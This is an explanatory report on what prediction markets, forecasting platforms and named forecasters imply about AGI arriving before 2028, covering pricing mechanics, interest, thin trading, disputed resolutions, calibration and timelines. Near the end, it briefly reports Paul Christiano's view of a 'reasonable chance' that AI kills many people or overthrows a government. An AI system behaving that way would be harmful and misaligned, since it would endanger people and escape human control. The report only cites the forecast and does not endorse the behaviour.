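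The two formulas give similar results near 50%. In a Manifold pool with 100 shares of each kind, a trader who spends 28.09 gets 50 Yes shares and moves the price from 50% to 62.1%, almost exactly as in the logarithmic example. Chen and Pennock analysed a market maker that is mathematically the same as Manifold's and found that, for the same maximum loss, its price is easier to move than the logarithmic price near 50% and harder to move near 0% and 100%. Manifold's rule is therefore slightly better suited to AGI questions with early deadlines, whose prices are often low.

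### How Metaculus combines and scores forecasts

For a yes/no question, Metaculus takes the median of its users' forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. For a date question, it combines users' probability distributions, again giving more weight to recent ones, and reports the median of the combined distribution.

If we number the forecasts from oldest to newest, forecast n gets a weight in the median proportional to e^√n. On a question with 1,800 standing forecasts, about as many people as have forecast on the "weakly general" AI question, the newest 60 or so would carry half the weight. This keeps forecasts that people made in 2021 and forgot about from slowing changes in the median. But a few dozen newcomers after a product launch can also move the date, even if none of the long-standing forecasters change their minds.

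Older articles sometimes quote a second figure, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with good records. Metaculus retired it in November 2024. It had been only slightly more accurate than the ordinary community forecast. On questions that resolved in 2021, their Brier scores, which measure error, were 0.107 and 0.108 respectively.

Because nobody stakes money, the scoring has to give people a reason to be honest. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that all its scores derive from the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Baseline score rescales this so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100. Someone who believes the chance of Yes is 10% does best by saying so:

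| Forecast | Score if No | Score if Yes | Average, if the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +99 | −564 | +32 |
| 5% | +93 | −332 | +50 |
| 10% | +85 | −232 | +53 |
| 20% | +68 | −132 | +48 |

A second score, the Peer score, compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question. Both scores are averaged over the full period the question was scheduled to be open, and if it resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. Without that rule, a forecaster could game a question on whether AGI will arrive before 2028 by saying 99% for most of that period and switching to 1% near the end, because only a Yes can end such a question early.

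Metaculus forecasters have no money tied up, so the corrections below for interest and for the value of money don't apply to them. They also have less to gain from updating an outdated forecast. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists leaderboards, tournament prizes and the desire to be right as its users' motives, and none of these is very strong on a question that may not resolve for years.

### Money that is locked up

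A contract with a distant deadline can tie up a trader's money for years. Suppose Yes costs 12 cents on a three-year contract, and a trader thinks the chance is only 5%. To bet against Yes, she has to pay 88 cents for a No contract that she expects to be worth 95 cents in three years. In a savings account at 4% interest, her 88 cents would grow to 99 cents without any risk.

She breaks even buying No at $0.95 / 1.04³, or 84.5 cents, which corresponds to a Yes price of 15.5 cents. She breaks even buying Yes at 4.4 cents, which is 5 cents discounted in the same way. If the Yes price is between these two, she should stay out of the market. A few enthusiasts who like owning Yes could therefore hold the price at 14 cents even if almost every well-informed person believed that the chance was 5%.

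Interest on open positions changes this calculation. In December 2026 Kalshi was paying 3.5% a year on both cash and open positions, down from 4.05% when it introduced the scheme. The rate can change at any time, and only eligible users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250 can earn it. Polymarket pays 4%, but only on a list of selected events. In March 2026 the list had 13 entries, all about elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine, and none about AI.

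The table shows the lowest Yes price at which our trader would gain by selling. We assume that she could earn 4% elsewhere and that her position keeps roughly the same value until the end.

| Time left | No interest on positions | 3.5% interest on positions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 15.5 cents | 6.5 cents |
| 2 years | 12.2 cents | 6.0 cents |
| 1 year | 8.7 cents | 5.5 cents |
| 3 months | 5.9 cents | 5.1 cents |

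The correction is therefore small on Kalshi for an American with a few hundred dollars in her account, but someone with $100 there is in the same position as a trader on Polymarket. The correction can be large on Polymarket for distant deadlines. It hardly matters for the contract on an OpenAI announcement by the end of 2026, which has only weeks left. Manifold's play money can't go into a savings account, but a trader can use it on questions that settle sooner, which probably has a similar effect.

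*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) uses contracts that trade below $1 despite a nearly certain outcome to estimate the cost of waiting for the payout. The paper describes prices on these exchanges as "discounted probabilities", and the discount also covers the chance that the exchange or the settlement process fails. Correcting for the discount narrowed the gap between prices and outcomes at long horizons, so some of what looks like bad forecasting is the cost of tying up money.

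### Thin trading

Fewer people may trade a position if it earns no interest. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) sets out the theory that well-informed traders will put less money into contracts that take a long time to settle, which widens the spreads on these contracts and makes their prices less accurate.

Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem*, a blog post by the founder of a trading-tools company, compares two Polymarket contracts. The contract on JD Vance winning the 2028 presidential election earned interest, and it took about $600,000 to move its price by a tenth of a percentage point. The contract on the Seattle Seahawks winning the next Super Bowl earned none, and $30,000 would have bought every No contract on offer. The post attributes the difference to interest, but a presidential election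 would probably attract more money even without it.

Kalshi's AGI contracts are much thinner than either of these. In 2026 their open interest, the value of the contracts that people held, was a few thousand dollars or less, and their spreads ran up to 9 cents. To see what that means for the price, take an invented order book with a bid of 24 cents, an ask of 33 cents and these offers to sell Yes:

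| Price | Contracts for sale | Cost of buying them all |
|---|---|---|
| 33 cents | 50 | $16.50 |
| 36 cents | 50 | $18.00 |
| 41 cents | 100 | $41.00 |

A trader who buys all 200 contracts spends $75.50 and pays 41 cents for the last one. If the trade before hers was a sale at 24 cents, a page that shows the latest trade would jump from 24% to 41%. A journalist could report that the odds of AGI had risen by 17 points in an afternoon, when one person had spent $75.50. Even without her, the displayed price could move between 24% and 33% as people bought or sold, though nobody had learned anything new.

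Other traders can correct a price that has moved too far, but they don't earn much by doing so. Someone who is sure the chance is 25% and sells 200 contracts at 30 cents expects to make $10. That hardly pays for the time it takes to read the rules carefully, let alone to form a good view on AI progress.

Turning good forecasts into profit is also harder than it sounds. Gu and colleagues, one of whom works for Kalshi, cite a test in which AI systems traded on their own forecasts. Every system lost money, including several that forecast better than the market. The researchers designed a better way to choose how much to bet and had Google's Gemini 3 try it on Kalshi for 26 days. Gemini started with $200 and finished with $360.67 after $26.31 in fees. Much of the gain came from a few trades, and without the best three and the worst three, the return was 24% instead of 80%. The system also skipped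 contracts with ambiguous rules, so it might well have avoided those on AGI announcements.

A move of a few cents in a thinly traded contract is weak evidence that anyone's opinion has changed, though the price can still be right. It helps to check the bid, the ask and the number of contracts available at each before trying to explain the move.

### What a dollar is worth after AGI

A contract on AGI arriving pays out only if AGI exists, and money may then be worth more or less to the trader than it is now. An extra dollar will matter less to her if AI has made most things cheap and everyone rich, but it may matter a lot more if AI has taken her job.

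Chen and Pennock give the general rule. For each outcome, multiply the trader's probability by the value to her of an extra dollar if that outcome happens, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. These are the prices at which she is willing neither to buy nor to sell. For a trader who thinks the chance of AGI is 20%, the rule gives the following:

- If a dollar is worth half as much to her in a world with AGI, her price is (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8), or about 11 cents.
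- If a dollar is worth the same either way, her price is 20 cents.
- If it is worth twice as much with AGI, her price is (0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8), or about 33 cents.

A price of 20 cents could therefore come from traders who put the chance of AGI at 33% and expect money to be worth half as much to them if it arrives, or from traders who put the chance at 11% and expect money to be worth twice as much. Someone who thinks AGI would kill everybody would have no use for the winnings, so she would sell Yes for almost nothing, however likely she thought AGI was.

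The size of this effect, and even its net direction, is hard to estimate. It should be largest for contracts on AI that transforms the economy. For contracts on an announcement of AGI, the correction is probably small, because OpenAI could make such an announcement without immediately changing a trader's rent, salary or savings.

A price can also differ from the average belief because traders disagree. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites a result by the economist Charles Manski that the two don't have to be equal. In a simple example, 100 traders have the same amount of money, and each bets all of it on whichever side looks underpriced. Thirty think the chance of AGI is 40%, and seventy think it is 5%. The market balances at 30 cents, where the thirty optimists buy Yes, the seventy sceptics buy No, and the two sides hold equal numbers of contracts.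 The average belief is only 15.5%. Real traders rarely bet everything, so the gap would usually be smaller, but opinions on AGI are about as divided as in this example.

### Disputed outcomes

The price of a contract that might end in a dispute also depends on how traders expect the ruling to go:

price = P(clear Yes) + P(disputed) × P(ruled Yes if disputed)

Suppose traders think there is a 10% chance that OpenAI will plainly announce AGI before the deadline, and a 30% chance that somebody important will instead say something that arguably counts as an announcement, as Greg Brockman did in September 2026. If they think such a dispute is equally likely to be settled as yes or no, the price should be 10% + 30% × 50% = 25%. If a news story reported this price as a 25% chance of OpenAI announcing AGI, its figure would be two and a half times the traders' estimate for a clear announcement.

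The price depends heavily on who makes the ruling. If traders expected a strict exchange to rule Yes in only 20% of disputes, the price there would be 16%. If they expected another exchange to rule Yes in 80% of disputes, the price there would be 34%, which is 18 points higher even though the traders agreed about what OpenAI would do.

A reader can't tell from the price alone how likely traders think a clear announcement is. A price of 25 cents is also what traders would pay if they saw a 24% chance of a clear announcement and only a 2% chance of a dispute. It helps to compare contracts that have the same deadline but different rules, and to check how the price moved after a remark that arguably counted under the rules. If the price rose sharply and stayed up, traders probably thought the remark had a real chance of counting.

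When Metaculus can't tell what happened, or a question's wording doesn't cover it, Metaculus can instead resolve the question as ambiguous or annul it, and then nobody gets a score. Forecasters therefore have reason to ignore outcomes they expect Metaculus to cancel. Forecasters who held the beliefs in the first example and expected every disputed case to go unscored would divide the 10% chance of a clear Yes by the 70% chance of a clear answer and forecast about 14%. The same beliefs would produce a price of 25% on an exchange.

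### How accurate prices have been

Markets have a good record in elections. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by academics, with national polls for the American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. According to Kota, the markets were closer than the polls to the eventual result 74% of the time, and the paper found that this advantage also held well before election day. But polls are fairly easy to beat months before an election, and these markets predicted shares of the vote, so their record doesn't show whether events priced at 10% happen 10% of the time.

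Studies usually find a favourite-longshot bias, in which contracts on unlikely events cost too much and contracts on likely events cost too little. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found this bias in a large set of past trades. Prices were reasonably accurate when a contract was close to expiring, but significantly biased for events further in the future.

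*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found the same bias in newer data from the big exchanges. Long before a contract resolves, prices on Kalshi sit too close to 50% in every subject the paper examined, and so do prices on Polymarket in the three subjects it could compare. The effect can be substantial even a week before resolution, when the paper estimates that a political contract priced at 70 cents has about an 83% chance of paying out. If the same correction applied to a 28-cent contract, the true chance would be roughly 15%. Nobody has estimated the correction for AGI contracts, so this example shows only how large it could be.

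The same paper found that prices in Kalshi's political markets were less accurate for large trades than for small ones. The calibration slope, which would be 1 if prices were accurate and rises as they bunch towards the middle, was 1.74 for trades of over 100 contracts and 1.19 for single-contract trades.

Play-money markets have a similar weakness on long-range questions. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that a few days after a year-long market opens, its price gives almost no information beyond the base rate (how often such markets resolve Yes). Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the first thousand units of trading.

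Defenders of prediction markets can reply that the bias shrinks as the deadline nears. Page and Clemen's results support this, and the Manifold analysis concluded that distant events are hard to predict at first but become easier later. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found that errors in sports markets change in a regular way as expiry approaches, so a reader could in principle correct for them. If much of the bias comes from locked-up money, it should fade as the wait gets shorter.

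The pattern isn't universal. The Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, studied Kalshi's prices on the day before 645 American primary elections (reported by HR NEWS, 2026). In the races that the group classed as competitive, underdogs won about 30% more often than the prices implied, so their contracts were too cheap. The group is an advocacy organisation and chose which races to call competitive, so this is weaker evidence than the academic studies, but it is a good reason not to adjust every low price downward automatically.

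None of these studies tests forecasts of AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration against. The expired contracts on an OpenAI announcement don't help much, because a few No results are about as likely if the true chance each year was 2% as if it was 10%. A contract on AGI before 2028 still has about a year to run, long enough for the bias to matter on an exchange that pays no interest. By November 2027 its price should be a better guide, but there will be little time left to act on it. The risk of a disputed ruling may not shrink as the deadline nears, since an executive can make an ambiguous remark on the last day.

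## What markets and forecasting platforms have said about AGI before 2028

Since early 2025, estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 have ranged from 15% on Manifold to about 56% on Metaculus. The table gives dated figures for deadlines from 2026 to 2030. Kalshi's prices come from Solflare and from PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, and Polymarket's April price comes from Struct's *Openai Markets*. The rows for Metaculus's two date questions are calculated from the three dates in each forecast, assuming the probability is spread evenly between them.

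| Date | Platform and question | Kind | Before 2026 | Before 2027 | Before 2028 | Before 2029 | Before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Manifold, AGI | Judged | 5% | 19% | 34% | 52% | 65% |
| July 2025 | Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | Checklist | 25% | 44% | 56% | 64% | 72% |
| October 2025 | Metaculus, claim by a major lab | Announcement | 1% | | | | |
| 28 March 2026 | Kalshi, any company | Announcement | | | | 56% | 57% |
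| 3 April 2026 | Kalshi, OpenAI | Announcement | | 15% | 26% | | 44% |
| 27 April 2026 | Polymarket, OpenAI | Announcement | | 16% | | | |
| 9 May 2026 | Manifold, AGI | Judged | | | 15% | | |
| 14 May 2026 | Polymarket, OpenAI | Announcement | | 14% | | | |
| 20 June 2026 | Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | Checklist | | 27% | 43% | 54% | 60% |
| 26 October 2026 | Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | Checklist | | 32% | 54% | 65% | Over 75% |
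| 26 October 2026 | Metaculus, "general" AI | Checklist | | Under 25% | Under 25% | 32% | 42% |

Only the October rows came after GPT-6 Astra and Greg Brockman's remark that he thought OpenAI had reached AGI. The exchange prices all date from before September, so they are a poor guide to what traders believed at the end of 2026.

Much of the spread in the forecasts corresponds to differences in the kind of question asked, as the rows for spring and early summer 2026 show. *Forecasting AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that different resolution criteria could explain the gap between Manifold and Metaculus. It favors Manifold's wording, which it considers closer to an actual definition of AGI. But resolution criteria can't explain all of the variation, because forecasts on a single question have also changed a lot over time.

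### Prices on Polymarket and Manifold

Polymarket's price for OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 has stayed low. Late in 2025, The Information reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that the company would announce AGI in the following year. Early in 2026, TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) put Polymarket's figure at 9%, but described it as the probability of AGI itself rather than of an announcement. The price was 16% in late April and 14% in mid-May, and about a week later it was trading at 11 or 12 cents.

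Most of these moves are too small to mean much. According to Polymarket, traders exchanged $68,632 on the contract between its opening in October 2025 and 14 May 2026. Struct's total for all markets tagged "OpenAI" was $251 million in late April, so the AGI contract accounted for roughly $1 in every $3,700. The contract's trades in May ranged from $1.61 to about $50. One trader bought 15 Yes shares at 12 cents and sold the same number at 10.6 cents within about an hour. Trades that small can move the displayed price by more than a point.

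Explanations that accompany a price can also be unreliable. The commentary on Polymarket's page in May said that traders favoured No partly because an independent panel would have to verify AGI. But that panel had almost certainly ceased to exist in April, when OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement, and the same commentary mentioned the change. Traders may have been relying on the panel anyway, but the commentary is weak evidence of that.

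Manifold's price for AGI before 2028 fell much further, from 34% in April 2025 to 15% in May 2026. Some of that fall was automatic, because an event with a deadline becomes less likely as time passes without it. In April 2025, Manifold's traders put 5% on AGI arriving before 2026 and another 14% on 2026. By 9 May 2026 all of the first period and about a third of the second had gone. If traders had otherwise kept the same beliefs, the price would have been about 27%:

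(34 − 5 − 5) / (100 − 5 − 5) = 27%

The other 12 points need another explanation. Traders may have become more sceptical about the technology. But in November 2025 the moderators had also tied the series to a test based on remote work and added their own review before any Yes. Either change could make a Yes less likely without making AI any less capable, so the price alone doesn't show whether traders' views of the technology changed.

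The Information's article also reported that Manifold's traders gave even odds that AGI would arrive before 2036. The April series had put that even-odds date in 2028. The later figure could easily have come from a different Manifold market with different rules, so the eight-year difference may not reflect a change in traders' forecasts over those eight months.

### The Metaculus medians

The longest record belongs to Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the easier of the two Metaculus questions. In July 2023 its median was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than forecasters had expected in early 2020, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). Since then the median has moved in both directions:

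| Date of forecast | "Weakly general" AI, median | Implied chance before 2028 | "General" AI, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 51% | 31 July 2032 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 56% | |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 56% | |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | Just over 50% | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 43% | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 54% | 8 November 2030 |

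Metaculus's median date for AGI moved 14 months later between August 2025, when it was the earliest in the table, and June 2026, when it was the latest. Over the same period, the chance of arrival before 2028 fell by only about 13 percentage points. Forecasters had spread their probability thinly over 2027 and 2028, so a modest change of opinion moved the median a long way. For questions about the 2028 deadline, calculating that chance directly is more useful than looking at the median.

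For much of this period, Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI also moved later about as fast as time passed. It moved 21 months later in the 19 months between July 2023 and February 2025, and just over eight months later in the nearly eight months between October 2025 and June 2026. At both the start and the end of that second period, it was about two years away.

A sensible forecaster would produce this pattern if she thought a system had the same chance of passing each year and none had passed yet, so it doesn't necessarily show a failure to learn. After a year without a pass, she would still be about as far from her median as when she started. The 2025 forecasts broke the pattern between February and July, when the Metaculus median moved earlier, reaching 2 May 2027 in July.

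Small changes in the median forecast for the harder question are mostly noise. Longterm Wiki, a site that keeps copies of the pages it cites, recorded a median of April 2033 on 26 February 2026. By 15 March the median had moved seven months earlier, to September 2032, and by June it had moved later again, to February 2033.

The change between June and October 2026 was much bigger. The harder question's median came forward by more than two years, to November 2030, and the easier question's by almost ten months. The harder question's upper-quartile date, by which forecasters put a 75% chance on arrival, came forward from June 2041 to October 2036, and a year earlier it had been June 2045. Forecasters seem to have lost confidence particularly in the very late dates.

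Astra, which OpenAI released in that period, may or may not have caused the shift, because two forecasts four months apart don't show whether the dates moved before or after the launch. A burst of new activity can also move a median by itself, and the easier question gained 65 comments in those four months, compared with 52 in the previous eight.

Metaculus also lets users list and vote on "key factors" that might shift a forecast date, but these don't explain past changes in the forecasts either. In October 2025, the top factor on Anthony's question was a Chinese war over Taiwan, with 27 votes. A joke about an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna had 22 votes, and an entry about AI agents that could reliably complete more than 50 steps had one.

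### The chance in each year

A set of prices with different deadlines contains an estimate for each year. The yearly hazard is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before. To calculate it, subtract the earlier price from the later one and divide by the chance that the event is still to come at the earlier deadline. Kalshi's prices for an OpenAI announcement on 3 April 2026 give:

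1. For 2027, (26 − 15) / (100 − 15) = 12.9%.
2. For 2028 and 2029 together, (44 − 26) / (100 − 26) = 24.3%.
3. For each of those two years separately, 1 − √(1 − 0.243) = 13.0%.

The hazard, meaning the chance of an announcement in a given year if none has come earlier, is almost the same in all three years. This suggests that traders had a rough idea of how likely an announcement was in any year, but no particular year in mind. If they had known of a reason for OpenAI to announce AGI in 2027, such as a planned product or a contract clause, the hazard should have been higher that year. If they had expected better AI to make an announcement increasingly likely, the hazard should have risen over time.

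The flat hazard rate therefore suggests that traders knew little about the timing, but it doesn't prove this. Traders might have expected OpenAI's systems to keep getting closer to AGI while the company became less interested in using the word, and these two effects could have cancelled out.

The hazard also came out flat partly by luck. If the contract for an announcement before 2028 had traded four cents lower, at 22 cents, the hazard would have been 8% in 2027 and 15% in each of the next two years. At 30 cents, it would have been 18% in 2027 and 11% in each of the next two years. Kalshi's AGI contracts have had spreads wider than that, so a small trade could have turned the flat hazard into a rising or falling one.

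The price for the rest of 2026 doesn't quite fit, because a 15% chance over nine months corresponds to about 20% for a full year. Traders may have expected something soon, or they may have overpriced the contract, as they often do with unlikely events.

If OpenAI makes no announcement in 2026 and traders still expect a 13% chance each year, the contract for an announcement before 2028 should start 2027 at about 13 cents, half its April price. The price would have halved without traders losing any confidence in AGI, because only one year would remain for an announcement.

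Manifold's prices in April 2025 implied a different pattern, in which the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it hadn't already, rose from 15% in 2026 to 19% in 2027 and 27% in both 2028 and 2029, then fell to 3% in 2030. The rise is roughly what one would expect from people who thought AI was improving quickly. But it is hard to see why AGI would be so likely in 2029 and then, if it hadn't arrived, so unlikely a year later. Each deadline has its own market, and the market for AGI before 2030 probably attracted optimists who didn't trade the one for 2031.

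### Prices that contradict each other

On 28 March 2026, PredictMarketCap listed a 51% chance that a company would announce AGI before April 2028 and a 48% chance that one would do so before July 2028. These figures can't both be right, because any announcement that met the April deadline would also meet the July one, so the July figure should be at least as high.

A trader who could have bought at those prices would have had a safe profit. No on the April deadline at 49 cents and Yes on the July deadline at 48 cents would have cost 97 cents together. The pair pays $1 if a company announces AGI before April or if none does before July, and $2 if the announcement comes in between. But the displayed prices may have come from trades on different days, and the spread and fees might have wiped out the profit.

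A second contradiction appeared between two exchanges. In April 2026, Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI before 2027 traded near 13 cents, while Polymarket's contract on OpenAI doing so traded near 16. Taken literally, these prices were inconsistent. An announcement by OpenAI would also count as an announcement by any company, so the Kalshi contract should have cost at least as much as Polymarket's.

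There are several possible explanations:

- The two prices may come from different moments or from different sides of a wide spread. With so little trading, this could account for the whole gap.
- Few people may trade on both exchanges, and those who do have to tie up money in each one until the contracts settle.
- The rules differ, and Polymarket's leave more room for an ambiguous remark to count.

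The difference in rules makes the apparent profit risky. A trader could have bought Yes on Kalshi for 13 cents and No on Polymarket for 84, again paying 97 cents for what looked like a payout of at least $1. But if an OpenAI executive made an ambiguous remark, Polymarket might settle as Yes and Kalshi as No, and she would lose the full 97 cents. A 3% chance of that would wipe out her expected profit, ignoring the small chance of collecting $2 if the markets settled the other way around. The risk looks higher than 3% after Brockman's remark in September.

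The rules probably aren't the full explanation, though, because Kalshi's own contract on OpenAI stood at 15% on 3 April. Prices for later deadlines were more sensible. In late March and early April, Kalshi's traders put 57% on any company announcing AGI before 2030 and 44% on OpenAI doing so, which leaves 13% for cases in which only other companies announce it.

Metaculus forecasters seem to expect superintelligence about ten months before "general" AI, even though general AI only has to pass four tests that at least some people can pass, including assembling a model Ferrari. In October 2026, they expected the first superintelligent AI to arrive 28.1 months after the first weak AGI. Their median date for weakly general AI was September 2027, which puts superintelligence at about January 2030. Their median for general AI was November 2030.

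This mismatch has several possible explanations. Adding two medians doesn't generally give the median of the total, and only 357 people had forecast the gap, compared with about 1,900 for the date of general AI. A superintelligence might also lack suitable robotic hands. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to combine answers from different questions into a single timeline.

### The record on deadlines that have passed

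So far, forecasters who bet against AGI by a given date have been right. Manifold's markets for AGI before 2024 and before 2025 both resolved No, as did the contracts on OpenAI announcing AGI in 2024 and in 2025. In October 2025, Metaculus's forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major lab would claim AGI by the end of that year.

Forecasts that a system would pass an easier test did worse. In March 2025, Manifold traders gave "weak AGI" a 29% chance of arriving by the end of the year. When that market opened, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025. That date passed without a resolution, and so did the January 2026 median that Metaculus had shown in 2023. This doesn't prove the forecasts wrong, because a median leaves half of the probability on later dates, and Metaculus could still resolve the question with an earlier date.

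The correct forecasts of No are weak evidence that the forecasters are well calibrated, partly because they aren't all independent. When contracts on two exchanges and a market on Manifold all resolve No for 2025, they count as close to one observation, because the same thing failed to happen in each case.

Even three separate years of Nos don't prove much, because a forecaster who is much too sceptical will be right every year until AGI arrives. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of AGI at 3% and another puts it at 13%. The chance of No in 2023, 2024 and 2025 is 0.97³, or 91%, if the first is right, and 0.87³, or 66%, if the second is right. Those three Nos therefore favour the first forecaster by only about 1.4 to 1. It would take about 21 years of Nos to favour her by 10 to 1, whereas a single Yes would favour the second by more than 4 to 1.

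Forecasts about particular AI abilities have been easier to check, and most were too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd also found that his own March 2025 projections for the end of 2026 were too low.

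In one especially clear miss, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

Astral Codex Ten describes two interpretations of such misses. Some experts regard them as essentially one mistake. AI abilities tend to improve together, so someone who underestimated progress between 2022 and 2026 would have missed many questions at once, and might do no worse than usual in future. Others suspect that the forecasting method is at fault. Good forecasters normally start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for present circumstances, which may work badly in a field where the big trends matter more than past frequency.

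If the second explanation is right, some of the low figures for AGI before 2028 are probably too low, especially on questions about what AI can do. The explanation matters less for questions about announcements, which also depend on what a company chooses to say.

### What AI forecasters add

AI systems have become good at forecasting. In a spring 2026 Metaculus tournament of about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and wars, humans took the top two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July. By November, the blog described the best AI forecasters as equal to or better than top humans on ordinary questions.

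Most of these systems are standard language models inside a scaffold, a program that guides them through research and combines several estimates. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, found that standard models were improving by about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale, and that a good scaffold added about as much as nine months of that progress. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argued in July that Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, trusted extrapolations of this trend too readily.

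No AI forecaster seems to have produced a widely cited date for AGI. The closest may be a group of Claude agents that traded on Manifold in early 2026 and rated AGI by 2027 as too aggressive a forecast. Anyone can buy an AI forecast, though. When Alexander asked FutureSearch's system for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, it answered 7% in five minutes, at a cost of $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

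The agreement is encouraging, but nobody will know until 2040 whether the forecasts were accurate. Three forecasters using the same history of failed vaccines are likely to reach similar numbers even if all of them are wrong. Researchers mostly test forecasting systems on questions that settle within months, and success on those may not carry over to questions with deadlines years away. The deadline for the question of AGI before 2028 is now only about a year away, so the time range is less of a problem than the subject, on which human and AI forecasters have made the same mistakes.

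A user can't easily correct for those mistakes with a prompt. People at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that if he asked an AI to assume very fast progress, it would raise its estimates on every question about AI without really working out what the assumption implied.

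## What named forecasters expect by 2028 and why they disagree

Unlike market prices, forecasts published under a forecaster's own name usually come with reasons. In November 2026, several of these forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier, mainly because of a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

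### The forecasts and their targets

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario "AI 2027", forecasts two events. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI so good at AI research that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect SAR in 2027, and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They assume nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose.

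Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. His co-author Eli Lifland's median was about 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He changed his mind less than the others because he already believed what the companies said about their own progress.

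The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). If that date is a median, the group puts the chance of superhuman AI before 2028 at slightly under 50%.

Scott Alexander's target is easier to meet. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, according to a reader who quoted him on Astral Codex Ten.

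People at the AI companies mostly describe a direction instead of giving a probability:

- Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, expects "broadly superhuman AI" around the end of 2027. People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027* notes that this is his personal forecast.
- Anthropic itself has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets this as AI that could automate virtually all AI research, along with most scientific work that people can do remotely.
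- OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.
- Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that the next year would have great consequences, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. He didn't say when it would arrive.

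Anthropic's prediction has the earliest deadline, and it looks likely to fail. METR found in October that the company's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. Todd suggests a rough correction for company leaders' forecasts, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. If the same factor of one to three applied to the 15 months left before OpenAI's target date, its AI researcher would arrive between March 2028 and late 2030. Nobody knows whether the factor holds over longer periods.

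Some of the most alarming recent statements are forecasts of harm rather than of AGI. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, said there was a "reasonable chance" of a world where AI kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government within six months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). That forecast depends on how AI systems behave and how well people protect themselves, as well as on what the systems can do.

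### How the AI Futures Project reached its dates

The project used several methods to estimate when SAR will arrive. "Research taste" in the table means judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
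| Extend the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that each gain in capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Run the project's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date because it includes the further acceleration that automation would cause. It gives a later date when the forecasters also require it to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

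The five methods aren't independent, so their agreement to within about 18 months is less reassuring than it looks. The last depends directly on METR's estimate, and the third uses Anthropic's own figures. If Anthropic is unusual, or if METR misread its data, several of these dates will be wrong in the same direction.

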